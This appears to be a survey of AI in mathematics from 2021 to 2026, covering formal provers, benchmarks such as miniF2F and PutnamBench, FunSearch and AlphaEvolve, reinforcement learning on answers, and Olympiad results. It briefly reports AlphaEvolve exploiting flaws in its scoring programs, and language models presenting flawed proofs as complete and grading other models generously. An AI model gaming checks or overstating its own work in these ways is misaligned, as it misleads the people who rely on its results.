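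For example, the search favours a tactic that leaves two goals with estimated chances of 0.5 each of being proved, which has the value 0.25, over one that leaves goals at 0.9 and 0.1, which has the value 0.09. Multiplying the chances assumes that the goals are independent, which Lample and colleagues accept as a simplification. As in rlCoP, the results of earlier rounds guide the choice of tactics.

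The models also trained continuously on the results while searches were still running, whereas expert iteration trains only after a round of searches finishes. The best version scored 41.0% on the miniF2F test half at pass@64, against 36.6% for GPT-f with expert iteration. However, its training included the statements, though not the proofs, of the validation half. A version trained on the same 327 exercises as GPT-f scored 40.6%, so the extra training made little difference. After a day of training, with about a ninth of GPT-f's computing time, it already scored 38.9%.

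Results on held-out Metamath theorems suggest that continuous training contributed more to this than the search did, though their effects are hard to separate. With a model trained only on human proofs, the new search proved 61.2% of the theorems in 32 attempts, five points more than GPT-f. Continuous training raised this to 72.4%. Researchers still work on such searches; *Reap* (2026), for instance, uses a small model.

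### Proofs from informal sketches

All these systems learned mostly from formal proofs, although people have written far more informal ones. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used informal proofs as plans for formal ones. One of the paper's examples, that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*, shows how the method's three stages fit together.

In the first stage, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. The proof here completes the square. The expression 28(*a* − 5/28)², which equals 28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28, is never negative. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the expression 28*a*² − 10*a* + 1 is not negative either, which is the claim.

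In the second stage, a language model turns the informal proof into a formal sketch in Isabelle. The sketch states each intermediate claim, such as the expansion of the square, but leaves its proof blank. The third stage uses Sledgehammer and 11 standard tactics to fill the blanks. If every blank is filled, Isabelle checks the complete proof, so a wrong informal proof can only waste an attempt.

Sledgehammer with the same tactics proved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems directly. Adding sketches based on human informal proofs raised this to 39.3%, and sketches based on informal proofs from the language model Minerva did almost as well, at 38.9%. Both results allowed 100 sketches per problem. Sketches that the model wrote without any informal proof achieved 34.0%, so most of the gain seems to have come from breaking problems into small claims and trying many times, with the informal proofs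 adding about five points.

### Retrieving lemmas

GPT-f and its successors in Lean relied on lemma names learned in training, which did not help with lemmas they had never seen. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) combined a language model with premise selection. Its prover, ReProver, represents statements as vectors, as DeepMath did, finds the 100 available lemmas and definitions closest to the current goal, and adds as much of their text as fits to the model's input. The model then writes a tactic, which may or may not use these facts.

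On a random selection of Mathlib theorems, ReProver proved 51.2%, compared with 47.6% for the same system without retrieval. Yang and colleagues distrusted this test because Mathlib often has near-identical theorems side by side, sometimes with identical proofs, so a model can succeed by copying. When they chose test theorems whose proofs used at least one fact that no training proof had used, both scores fell by about half, to 26.3% with retrieval and 23.2% without, though the gain from retrieval stayed at about three points. Earlier Mathlib scores, including PACT's 48.4%, also came from random selections and are probably too high for the same reason.

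Another problem was that the software Polu and colleagues had used to connect their models to Lean rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs, which made earlier scores too low. LeanDojo reduced this to 1.4%. Earlier language-model provers had also been private and often very expensive to train, whereas LeanDojo was free to use and ReProver needed only five days of training on one GPU.

ReProver scored 26.5% on the test half of miniF2F with one attempt per problem (pass@1). The system in the original miniF2F tests had scored 24.6% with one attempt and 29.2% with eight.

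### ProofNet and PutnamBench

*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) covers more advanced mathematics, with 371 problems, mainly from undergraduate textbooks, in subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology. Each problem has a formal statement in Lean 3, an informal statement and an informal proof, so the benchmark can test translation as well as proving. ReProver achieved the first proving score on it, 13.8% at pass@1.

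*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from the Putnam competition, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. It launched with 640 problems, all formalized in Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 of them also in Coq. It has no training set. To reduce contamination, the team published no formal proofs, though informal solutions to such well-known problems may well be in models' training data.

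About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer, which may be a number, a set or a function, along with a proof that it is right. In miniF2F, the formal statement of such a problem contains the answer, which can make the problem much easier. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate, so researchers can either supply it or make the system find it.

The first systems tested solved almost none of the 640 problems. In Isabelle, the sketching method of Jiang and colleagues solved four and Sledgehammer alone solved three. In Lean, ReProver solved none and GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, solved one with ten attempts per problem. That problem asks for a proof that, for all integers *a* and *b* of at least 2, there are positive integers *x*, *y* and *z* with *ab* = *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1. Even here, the hard part was writing expressions that the goal did not contain. GPT-4 chose *x* = *a* − 1,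 *y* = *b* − 1 and *z* = 1, and standard tactics completed the proof.

### From launch to saturation

Progress was slow until 2023 and then very fast. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, used reinforcement learning and much larger models than earlier systems, and wrote long stretches of proof at once instead of one tactic at a time.

| Date | System | Language | miniF2F test half | PutnamBench | Attempts per problem |
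|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Fixed list of tactics (Zheng and colleagues) | Lean | 18.0% | | 1 |
| September 2021 | GPT-f with PACT (Zheng and colleagues) | Lean | 29.2% | | 8 |
| February 2022 | GPT-f with expert iteration (Polu and colleagues) | Lean | 36.6% | | 64 |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search (Lample and colleagues) | Lean | 41.0% | | 64 |
| October 2022 | Formal sketches (Jiang and colleagues) | Isabelle | 39.3% | | 100 |
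| June 2023 | ReProver (Yang and colleagues) | Lean | 26.5% | | 1 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4 (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | Lean | | 1 of 640 | 10 |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean | 88.9% | 49 of 658 | 8,192 (miniF2F); 1,024 (PutnamBench) |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Lean | 99.6% | 331 of 657 | repeated revision, no fixed number |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Lean | | 88% | repeated revision, no fixed number |

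The number of PutnamBench problems varies because its maintainers added and revised some. Differences in formal language and number of attempts make the table useless for ranking systems that are a few points apart, but they can't explain the overall change. By July 2025 miniF2F was saturated, with only one problem in its test half unsolved, and PutnamBench went from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved in about a year and a half.

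Scores also depend on how the problems are formalized, and some miniF2F statements were wrong or too easy. Polu and colleagues reported solving two IMO problems but noted that one was a much weaker version of the original. Jiang and colleagues published corrections to numerous errors but tested on the uncorrected statements to compare their results with earlier ones. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal statements disagreed in more than half of the 488 problems.

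Both benchmarks also left out much of mathematics. Geometry and combinatorics are rare in miniF2F because they were hard to express in most proof assistants, and PutnamBench started with only 26 problems in combinatorics and nine in probability. People had already solved every problem, usually with a fairly short proof, and none required a system to develop a new theory or decide what was worth proving.

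The standard tests used problems that people had already translated into formal statements, so a system did not have to read them as a contestant would. Ospanov and colleagues tested both steps together, using one model to translate each informal problem into Lean and another to prove the result. The best combination solved 40% of the original miniF2F and 70% after the team corrected the benchmark's statements, so faulty statements had caused many of the earlier failures.

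## Machine learning that finds patterns and examples, 2021–2026

Theorem provers start from a statement that someone has already chosen. From 2021, other researchers used machine learning to find patterns that might hold in general, or objects with unusual properties, and left people or simple programs to check them. Checking an object is often easy. If a conjecture says that all graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them) have a certain property, a single graph without that property disproves it, however the graph was found.

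### Predicting one quantity from others

In mathematics a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. Others come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for an unknown link between the two kinds:

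1. They calculated the signature and various geometric invariants for large sets of knots, including all 1.7 million with up to 16 crossings.
2. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right for 78% of the knots held back for testing, against 25% for chance, so some relationship probably existed.
3. For each input *xᵢ* they calculated the average size of ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*, which measures how much a small change in that input changes the network's error *L*. Three inputs stood out. All three described the shape of the region close around the knot, through a real number *λ* and the two parts of a complex number *μ*. A new network that received only these three did just as well.
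4. The mathematicians on the team combined the three inputs into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of *λ*/*μ*. A simple linear formula using the slope alone also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy.

The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature. The team conjectured that the difference between them was never more than a constant multiple of the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The team found counterexamples among almost 36,000 knots that they had built specially to test it. They then proved a weaker statement,

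|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* · vol / inj³,

where *σ* is the signature, vol is the volume, inj is another geometric measurement (the injectivity radius) and *c* is a constant.

The other result concerns permutations, the ways of ordering a list. Certain swaps of two entries lead step by step from one permutation to others. The Bruhat interval between two permutations contains every permutation on the routes between them. For example, the interval from 213 to 321 consists of 213, 231, 312 and 321, which the swaps connect in a square. Each pair of permutations also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which matters in representation theory, the study of symmetry. According to a conjecture from the early 1980s, the shape of the interval, without any labels, determines the polynomial.

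The team again trained a network to make the prediction. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (Williamson, 2023) reports about 98% accuracy after less than a day of training on some 20,000 intervals. Williamson, a co-author of the 2021 work, took this as reasonable evidence that a rule existed. When the team looked at which parts of the intervals most affected the predictions, swaps involving the first or last entry came up unusually often. This led them to prove that every interval splits into a hypercube (a square or cube in any number of dimensions) and an interval between shorter permutations, and that a formula gives the polynomial from these two pieces.

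Finding that particular split requires the labels, so the theorem does not settle the conjecture. But many intervals split in several ways, and the formula seemed to work for every split. The team checked about 3 million intervals for permutations of up to seven items and over 130,000 larger ones. A proof that the formula always works would settle the conjecture for permutations, but nobody had one when Williamson wrote in 2023.

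### Did the network guide anyone's intuition?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the paper overstated deep learning's contribution. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argued that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result. There were only twelve inputs, three of them mattered, and the relationship was simple, so a network with 200,000 parameters was an odd choice. Davis accepted that the network did much more in the work on permutations, but even there its error rate fell to about a fortieth of its previous level once mathematicians had put the data in a suitable form.

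Davis also objected to the title's claim about guiding intuition. In Davis's view, the networks had marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying, as other computer experiments in mathematics had done for decades. DeepMind (2021) had gone further than the title when it announced the work, writing that "we guided Professor Lackenby to discover a new quantity".

The team does not seem to have published a reply. Their results partly support Davis, since a linear formula matched the network once they had the slope. But the slope is a ratio, which a linear formula applied to the original measurements could not have expressed. A standard statistical method might still have picked out the three relevant inputs. Later work also suggests that deep networks are not essential to this approach. Ju and Dong describe how researchers used logistic regression, a much simpler method,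 to sort elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) by rank, an important invariant. While investigating why it worked so well, the researchers found an unexpected wave-like pattern in the data, now known as murmurations, which number theorists have since studied in depth.

The knot theorem is still interesting. In TechTalks' *DeepMind’s AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021), the knot theorist Mark Brittenham calls the connection remarkably direct and a sign of something fundamental that the field does not yet fully understand. In 2023, Williamson described the method more modestly than the original paper's title had. He said that deep learning had so far had little effect on pure mathematics, and that using it in research was still hard, but possible.

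### Building an object one move at a time

In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to look for counterexamples. One of the conjectures, as Williamson explains, said that every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 points satisfies

*λ* + *μ* ≥ √(*n* − 1) + 1.

Here *λ* is the graph's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from the table of which points are joined, and *μ* is the most lines one can choose without any two sharing a point. (These are unrelated to the *λ* and *μ* of knots.) A star, with one central point joined to all the others, has *λ* = √(*n* − 1) and *μ* = 1, so it meets the bound exactly. Wagner needed a graph whose *λ* + *μ* was slightly below the bound.

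A graph with 19 points has 171 possible lines, and there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose among them. Wagner's program went through the possible lines in a fixed order, and a neural network gave the probability of including each one, given the choices so far. The program generated many graphs this way and calculated a score, *λ* + *μ* − √(*n* − 1) − 1, for each. It kept the lowest-scoring tenth or so, trained the network to give higher probabilities to the choices that had produced them, and repeated these steps. The training soon made tree-like graphs more likely, and eventually the program found one with 19 points and a score below zero. The same method disproved several other conjectures.

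AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system, treated multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) as a game. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to 2 × 2 blocks and then within them, reduces the 64 multiplications to 7² = 49.

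Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, represented matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones. A one means that the product of a particular entry of the first matrix and a particular entry of the second contributes to a particular entry of the answer. In a game played on this grid, each move subtracts a grid of a special form and loses one point. The game ends when only zeros remain. The moves then describe a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

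Most versions of this game have more than a trillion possible moves at each step, so AlphaTensor used a neural network to suggest moves and tree search to explore them. Solving a grid is hard, but a program can easily make one with a known solution by picking random moves and adding up their grids. Fawzi and colleagues trained the network on such examples as well as on its own games.

AlphaTensor multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, it multiplied a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. When a program applies the 47-multiplication algorithm repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix, the work for an *N* × *N* matrix modulo 2 grows as about *N*^2.778 instead of *N*^2.807.

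### Evolving programs: the cap set problem

Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who worked on AlphaTensor, called it "great at matrix multiplication, but basically nothing else". A later DeepMind system, FunSearch, was easier to adapt because it searched for short computer programs that build an object. A language model wrote new versions of these programs, and an ordinary program scored what they built.

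In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch mainly to the cap set problem. The problem concerns lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, which are added entry by entry modulo 3, so that 2 + 2 = 1. Three different lists lie on a line if they add up to zero in every entry. A cap set is a collection of lists with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given *n*. Mathematicians know the answer only up to *n* = 6.

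FunSearch used a fixed program, written by people, that sorts all the lists by priority and then goes through them in order, adding each one to the collection unless it would complete a line. The score is the size of the final collection. The language model had to write only the function that assigns priorities.

Suppose that the first candidate gives every list the same priority. If the fixed program goes through equal lists in numerical order, it ends up with exactly those that contain no 2. For *n* = 3 there are eight of them, so the score is 8. The following function, an illustration and not one of FunSearch's, does better:

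```python
def priority(v):
    return 1 if v[2] == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3 else 0
```

It gives priority to lists whose last entry is the sum of the squares of the other two. There are nine such lists, from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2), and no three lie on a line. The score is therefore 9, the largest possible for *n* = 3.

| Source of the cap set | *n* | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priorities | 3 | 8 |
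| Function above | 3 | 9 |
| Equal priorities | 8 | 256 |
| Best known before FunSearch | 8 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 8 | 512 |

FunSearch started with a trivial function. It repeatedly showed the language model two high-scoring functions, labelled as successive versions, and prompted it to write the next version. It discarded any function that failed to run, scored the rest and stored them for later rounds. To avoid getting stuck, it kept several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted them with copies of the best functions from the other half. Each experiment used about a million functions, and only four out of 140 experiments reached 512.

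For large *n*, the largest cap set grows roughly as *Cⁿ* for some constant *C*. FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, then noticed from the code that the winning function treated certain groups of entries in the same way. The team restricted the search to constructions with this symmetry, a much smaller set, and raised the bound to 2.2202.

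Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, found this exchange the most interesting part of the project but was otherwise unimpressed. FunSearch never gave the language model a description of the problem, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not have used that ability. Davis later wrote in a comment on Gary Marcus's blog that some of the scientists had read the review, and that they disagreed with some of its evaluations but confirmed that its content was accurate as far as they had checked.

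The language model still made the search much faster. On a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch's best run began 1,161 points short of the maximum score. It was 468 points short after 840 calls to the model and reached the maximum after about 1.7 million. When the team replaced the model with hand-written rules for changing the code, the search needed over a million attempts to get within 800 points. The model's ability to write sensible code apparently helped a great deal, even without information about the problem.

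Davis thought FunSearch was one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) counts four mathematical problems for FunSearch and thirteen for its successor, AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, changes whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also uses stronger language models, gives them more information about the problem, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its early results included better ways to multiply matrices of complex numbers and a better lower bound for a kissing number (the most balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping), as *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*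 (2026) notes.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an object instead of building it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore lead to a fast search through millions of candidates. The best programs early in a run tended to explore widely, while later ones tended to make small, specialized refinements.

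The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved on the best known result for 23 of them, equalled it for 36 and fell short for eight. The improvements were small. The 36 ties are hard to interpret, because in some cases the known result was already the best possible, and the language models may have seen published solutions in training. Javier Gómez-Serrano said an expert could probably have matched any single result in a few months. The team needed a day or two per problem, although they were not experts in many of the fields.

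Expert advice still helped. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets in a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime. (For every point in the plane, such a set contains all the other points on at least one line through it.) Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about *q* log *q* points. When the team told it that leaving out about *q*^1.5 was possible, without saying how, it eventually found several ways to do so, though nobody can give such a hint with certainty on an open problem.

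AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scoring. For instance, if a scoring program checks only at selected points that a function is positive, one that becomes negative between them can still score well.

### Hypercubes that nobody had asked for

In October 2025 Ellenberg, Williamson and three other mathematicians wanted to find pairs of permutations with a large *d*-invariant, loosely a measure of how complicated the Bruhat interval between them is. Wagner, by then at DeepMind, ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight. Quanta Magazine reports that the system produced about 50 lines of Python and that the mathematicians then began working out what the code did.

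Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of 2, which made it simple enough to analyse by hand. The group found that the intervals the program produced were enormous hypercubes, like the square from 213 to 321 but in many more dimensions. Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". They published the result as a preprint on January 3, 2026.

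The score measured only the *d*-invariant, so the mathematicians had to recognize the hypercubes themselves. They could do so because the output was a short program. A bare list of permutations would have been much harder to read, since 16 items have about 21 trillion orderings. Williamson's team had also found hypercubes in the 2021 study, but only after designing and training a special network. Williamson estimated that an experiment that would have taken two weeks two years earlier now took 20 minutes, though most such experiments still failed.

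### Scores, examples and theorems

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score that rewards partial progress. One of the 67 problems required arranging cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the cylinders that touch does not reward near misses, so Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. Many mathematical questions have no such measure. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right.

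An example can disprove a general claim, as Wagner's graph did, but it usually can't prove one. FunSearch's cap set shows that the largest cap set for *n* = 8 has at least 512 members, but it doesn't rule out a larger one. That would take an argument about all larger sets, either from people or from the proof-writing systems that began to settle open problems in 2025. The best upper limit for the constant *C* is still about 2.756, from a proof that Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt published in 2017. FunSearch raised the lower limit from 2.2180 to 2.2202, which closed less than half a percent of the gap.

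Georgiev and colleagues got from examples to a theorem in a few cases by asking for a single program that worked for many sizes at once. One problem concerned Kakeya sets in arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, which contain a line in every direction and should have as few points as possible. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points whenever *p* is one more than a multiple of 4. For *p* = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The two largest terms were already known, so the improvement was slight. Another DeepMind system, Deep Think, proved the formula in ordinary prose, and AlphaProof turned that proof into a formal one in Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

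## From school word problems to perfect Olympiad scores, 2021–2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and graders mark the proof as well as the answer. In 2021 AI was far from able to solve such problems. Over the next five years, some researchers trained language models to solve problems in ordinary prose, starting with exercises for children. Others built on the formal provers and had people translate the problems into a formal language such as Lean.

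### GSM8K and MATH

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems with solutions in prose. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. Every problem takes two to eight such steps, and a program checks only the final number.

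A mistake in any step can make the final answer wrong, and language models made many mistakes. A model with 6 billion parameters, trained on the problems, solved 20.6% of the test set when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% through size alone, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

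OpenAI improved its results by training a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The system wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct, which helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. On one sample of problems, OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% and a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Writing more than 400 solutions per problem made the results worse, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

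MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Again, a program marks only the final answer. The best language model got 6.9% right. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 90%.

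Models scored lower on MATH when they wrote out the steps before answering. Larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones, and on that trend a score of 40% would have required about 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that progress would probably need new algorithms.

### Minerva and step-by-step reasoning

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%.

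Minerva had 540 billion parameters, far fewer than 10³⁵. Google made it by training PaLM, a general language model, further on scientific papers and web pages, taking care to preserve the formulas. Google then used two methods that required no more training.

The first was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model continues in the same style, writing its reasoning before its answer. This alone had raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so written steps give it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. The steps help only if they are mostly right, which is probably why they had not helped the weaker models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH.

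The second was majority voting. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. If 30% of the solutions reach the right answer and the other 70% are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer still wins the vote. Voting raised Minerva's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that making the same models bigger would not be enough, but the missing ideas turned out to be simple.

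### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Prompting makes better use of a model without changing it. The next advance came from training models on their own attempts at problems with known answers:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.
3. Training makes the text of the rewarded solutions more likely and that of the others less likely.

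*Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) describes this as a game in which each move adds a token and the reward usually comes only at the end, so nobody has to grade the individual steps.

A widely used version called GRPO, from DeepSeek, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. Its training weight is

(*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are right, then *m* = 0.25 and *s* ≈ 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As with expert iteration, training works best on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

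The AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), suits this method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 74% on that year's AIME, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method. Training that rewarded only correct answers and the right format raised the score of DeepSeek's model R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same exam.

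During this training, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and the model more often went back to check a step or try another approach. Asperti and colleagues suggest that models pick up such habits before reinforcement learning starts, from ordinary web text in which phrases like "wait" or "hold on a second" often come just before a correction.

### Correct answers without proofs

Rewarding a model for its final answer also rewards lucky guesses and bad arguments. Google's team estimated that about 8% of the correct answers from a smaller version of Minerva came from faulty reasoning. The share can be much higher on Olympiad problems, where the answer is often easy to guess but hard to prove.

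Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO is a good example. It asks for all positive integers *k* such that

(C(*n*, 0)*ᵏ* + C(*n*, 1)*ᵏ* + … + C(*n*, *n*)*ᵏ*) / (*n* + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For *n* = 2 the expression is (2 + 2*ᵏ*)/3, which is a whole number only when *k* is even. A few more small cases suggest that every even *k* works, and this is the correct answer. A program that marks answers would give full credit at this point. A USAMO grader would give very little, because nearly all the difficulty is in proving that even values of *k* work for every *n*.

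In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested how well models trained this way could write proofs. They gave the six USAMO problems to leading models within hours of their release, too soon for solutions to be in the training data, and added newer models later, for 11 in all. Each model tried each problem four times. Two graders marked each solution, and all the graders had been on national IMO teams or reached the last stage of selection.

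On problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. A May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 had the best total, 12.6 out of 42, and seven of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less. One of these, o1-pro, averaged 1.2 points and cost $228 to run.

Faulty logic was the most common error. Models called essential steps trivial, or checked a pattern in small cases and assumed it always held. They often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts. One model, QwQ, worked out that every even *k* satisfied problem 5 but then gave only 2 as its boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed the training, which typically requires one boxed answer so that a program can find it.

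The models almost always presented their solutions as complete, whereas people usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. Two attempts by o3 were the notable exceptions. The models were also poor graders. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 had a marking scheme and a correct solution to refer to, but they awarded up to 22 times as many points as the human graders.

Despite the low scores, models could write some correct proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), 82.7% of 564 model-written solutions to Putnam problems were correct, compared with 35.1% of 190 solutions to USAMO problems. The models had probably seen some of these older problems in training, which may have inflated both figures.

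A year later the picture was completely different:

| USAMO | Model or contestants | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3-mini | 0.9 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.2 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.2 |
| 2026 | Median of 340 human contestants | 6 |
| 2026 | Best human contestant | 35 |

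The 2026 model scores come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which reports them as percentages. The human scores are from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026). *Beyond Benchmarks* shows an even steeper rise, with the best model released before the 2025 contest scoring just below 5%. It apparently counts Gemini 2.5 Pro as released after the contest, while Petrov and colleagues count it as released before.

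Automatic grading improved too. GPT-5.4's marks for three of the 2026 models were within one percentage point of the human marks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave Claude Opus 4.6 a mark of 66%, while people gave it 47%. Better graders also made better training possible. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in prose proofs, with a further check that the faults were real, and rewarded another model for writing proofs that passed the first model's check. The reward therefore depended on the whole argument, as it already did for systems that wrote in Lean.

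### AlphaGeometry

Formal provers first approached Olympiad level in geometry. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, described in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model to propose the extra points that symbolic deduction alone cannot introduce.

Suppose a triangle *ABC* has *AB* = *AC* and the goal is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. AlphaGeometry first runs a deduction engine, an ordinary program that applies rules of geometry and solves equations for angles and lengths until it finds nothing new. If the engine hasn't reached the goal, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The engine then runs again. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. For harder problems, this cycle repeats many times.

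The model needed examples of useful constructions, and few human proofs existed in a suitable form. The team therefore generated random diagrams and let the engine deduce everything it could. For each conclusion, a program traced which points its proof used. Some of these points were not needed to state the conclusion, like *D* in the example above. The team moved them from the statement to the proof and trained the model to supply them. The method produced about 100 million theorems without using any human proofs, and 9 million of these theorems needed an extra construction.

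AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022. The best earlier program solved 10, AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone solved 14, and an average gold medallist would have solved about 26. People first had to translate the problems into the system's language, which could not express some kinds of geometry problem, such as those about inequalities.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

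AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean and so is not limited to one subject. The company announced its results in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The training starts from prose:

1. A language model translates about a million prose problems into Lean, often in several ways, which gives around 80 million formal statements.
2. For each statement, the system searches for a proof or a disproof. A network suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from completion, and a tree search decides which tactics to explore.
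3. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on it. Shorter proofs earn more.

Lean's check is the only source of reward, so a faulty argument is never rewarded. Bad translations do little harm, because proving or disproving a statement that no longer matches the original problem is still useful practice.

For the hardest problems, a language model also writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and related statements. The system trains on these while it continues to attempt the original problem.

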